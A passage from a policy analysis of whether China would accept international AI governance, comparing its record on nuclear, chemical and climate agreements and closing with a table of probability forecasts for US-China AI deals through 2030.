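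The money would more plausibly go to poorer countries, to help them use AI and to win their support for a treaty. China would then face the question it avoids in the climate talks, whether it should be obliged to pay. The climate record suggests that it would ask developed countries to finance the fund, refuse any fixed share for itself and give its own aid through WAICO, where it chooses what to offer. The United States could pay into the fund without exporting chips to China. That might influence China indirectly, since China finds it hard to oppose what most developing countries want.

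### Where the comparison weakens

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many stress the differences: AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can still show what will fail. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. One work in the review concludes that rivals will see the same motive in any AI plan that locks in one country's lead.

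China's objections to the NPT and the test ban support that conclusion. But Hatz searched only for works in English, so the review may miss how Chinese scholars interpret the same history.

China's position has also changed. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China's much smaller arsenal still gives it little reason to accept nuclear limits. But its best AI models are much closer to the American ones, so it has less reason to demand that the leader cut first. However, a country that hopes to overtake its rival may dislike limits more than one that expects to stay behind, and the 1990s record includes no case in which China hoped to overtake.

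China once had to join other countries' organisations or stay out. With WAICO, it can offer an alternative, which weakens the threat of isolation that helped bring it into the NPT. China might try to have a UN treaty run from Shanghai, or use WAICO's members to press for softer terms.

Private ownership makes compliance harder to predict. China has complied worst where companies could profit from breaking the rules, which is a bad sign for AI. But Belfield argues that the size of AI projects would make compliance easier to monitor. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, so regulators would have to watch only five to ten companies worldwide, whereas China's environmental agency had to deal with more than 1,000 small foam makers. This holds only as long as the most dangerous models need the most computing power.

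Inspection methods for AI are much less developed than they were for chemicals or nuclear tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favour a pause in AI development, concede that some of the mechanisms they propose, particularly changes to chips, are not ready. Baker, whose work Hatz cites, is more hopeful, provided that inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments start developing the methods early. Any reluctant government can also cite the immature methods as a respectable reason to wait.

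The biggest difference may be American policy. The United States helped write the test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it pressed China for most of its export pledges. In Shenzhen, by contrast, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's record is much better evidence of how it responds to American demands than of what it does when the United States rejects rules.

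### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists can point to common ground on AI itself. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Johnston found that taking part in security institutions led Chinese officials to accept more limits, which is a reason to expect more common ground. Sha Zukang, a former Chinese ambassador, expects China to ratify the test ban if the United States does, which implies that American restraint could lead to Chinese restraint.

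The overlap in documents is weak evidence that either government would accept limits, because two governments can worry about the same risk and each still want the other to stop first. The team also collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked the American executive order on AI safety that was central to the comparison. Sha's prediction remains untested, and Russia's ratification in 2000 did not lead China to ratify.

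The best case for doubting that China will accept AI rules comes from its approach to nuclear weapons. Wu, the Tsinghua professor, describes a tradition of putting military development first, and Zhao reports that Beijing wants stable relations with Washington before it discusses nuclear limits. If China's leaders come to believe that advanced AI is as vital to national power as nuclear weapons, the same attitudes should apply.

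Even so, China did stop nuclear testing over its own military's objections. Much of AI is an ordinary industry, and China has accepted limits on industries when the terms suited it. Wu himself thinks the tradition can change. The sceptics are probably right about any limit on military AI or on China's most advanced models in the next few years. Their case is weaker on incident warnings and civilian inspections, which would not have to reveal anything the army wants to hide.

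### Tests of the predictions

The odds below are rough judgements, and the record is too small to calculate them.

| Prediction | Odds | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States open the incident channel by the end of 2027 | 80% | Each names an office and they agree on what to report | The dialogue lapses, or China suspends it over Taiwan |
| China reports a serious failure of a Chinese model before outsiders reveal it, by the end of 2028 | 15% | A confirmed alert from Beijing | Washington learns of an incident from researchers or the press |
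| China accepts a binding, inspected limit on training before the United States does, by 2030 | 3% | Chinese ratification without an American one | China makes its consent depend on Washington's |
| If the United States signs such a treaty, China signs within a year | 60% | China bargains over inspection votes and deadlines | China demands that American companies first cut their computing power |
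| China joins an American-led group controlling chips by 2030 | 2% | China applies, or accepts inspections in return for chips | More UN resolutions against export controls |
| China and the United States agree on limits for releasing dangerous weights by 2030 | 20% | Both adopt matching licence rules | China restricts weights alone, or uses access to them in trade talks |

The G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026 will be an early test of the bargaining. Trump and Xi are due to meet there a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January. If they exchange computing licences for a duty to report incidents, side payments will have become part of AI diplomacy sooner than the record suggests. We would learn much less from a deal limited to tariffs and soybeans, since the two governments have good reason to settle the easy matters first.
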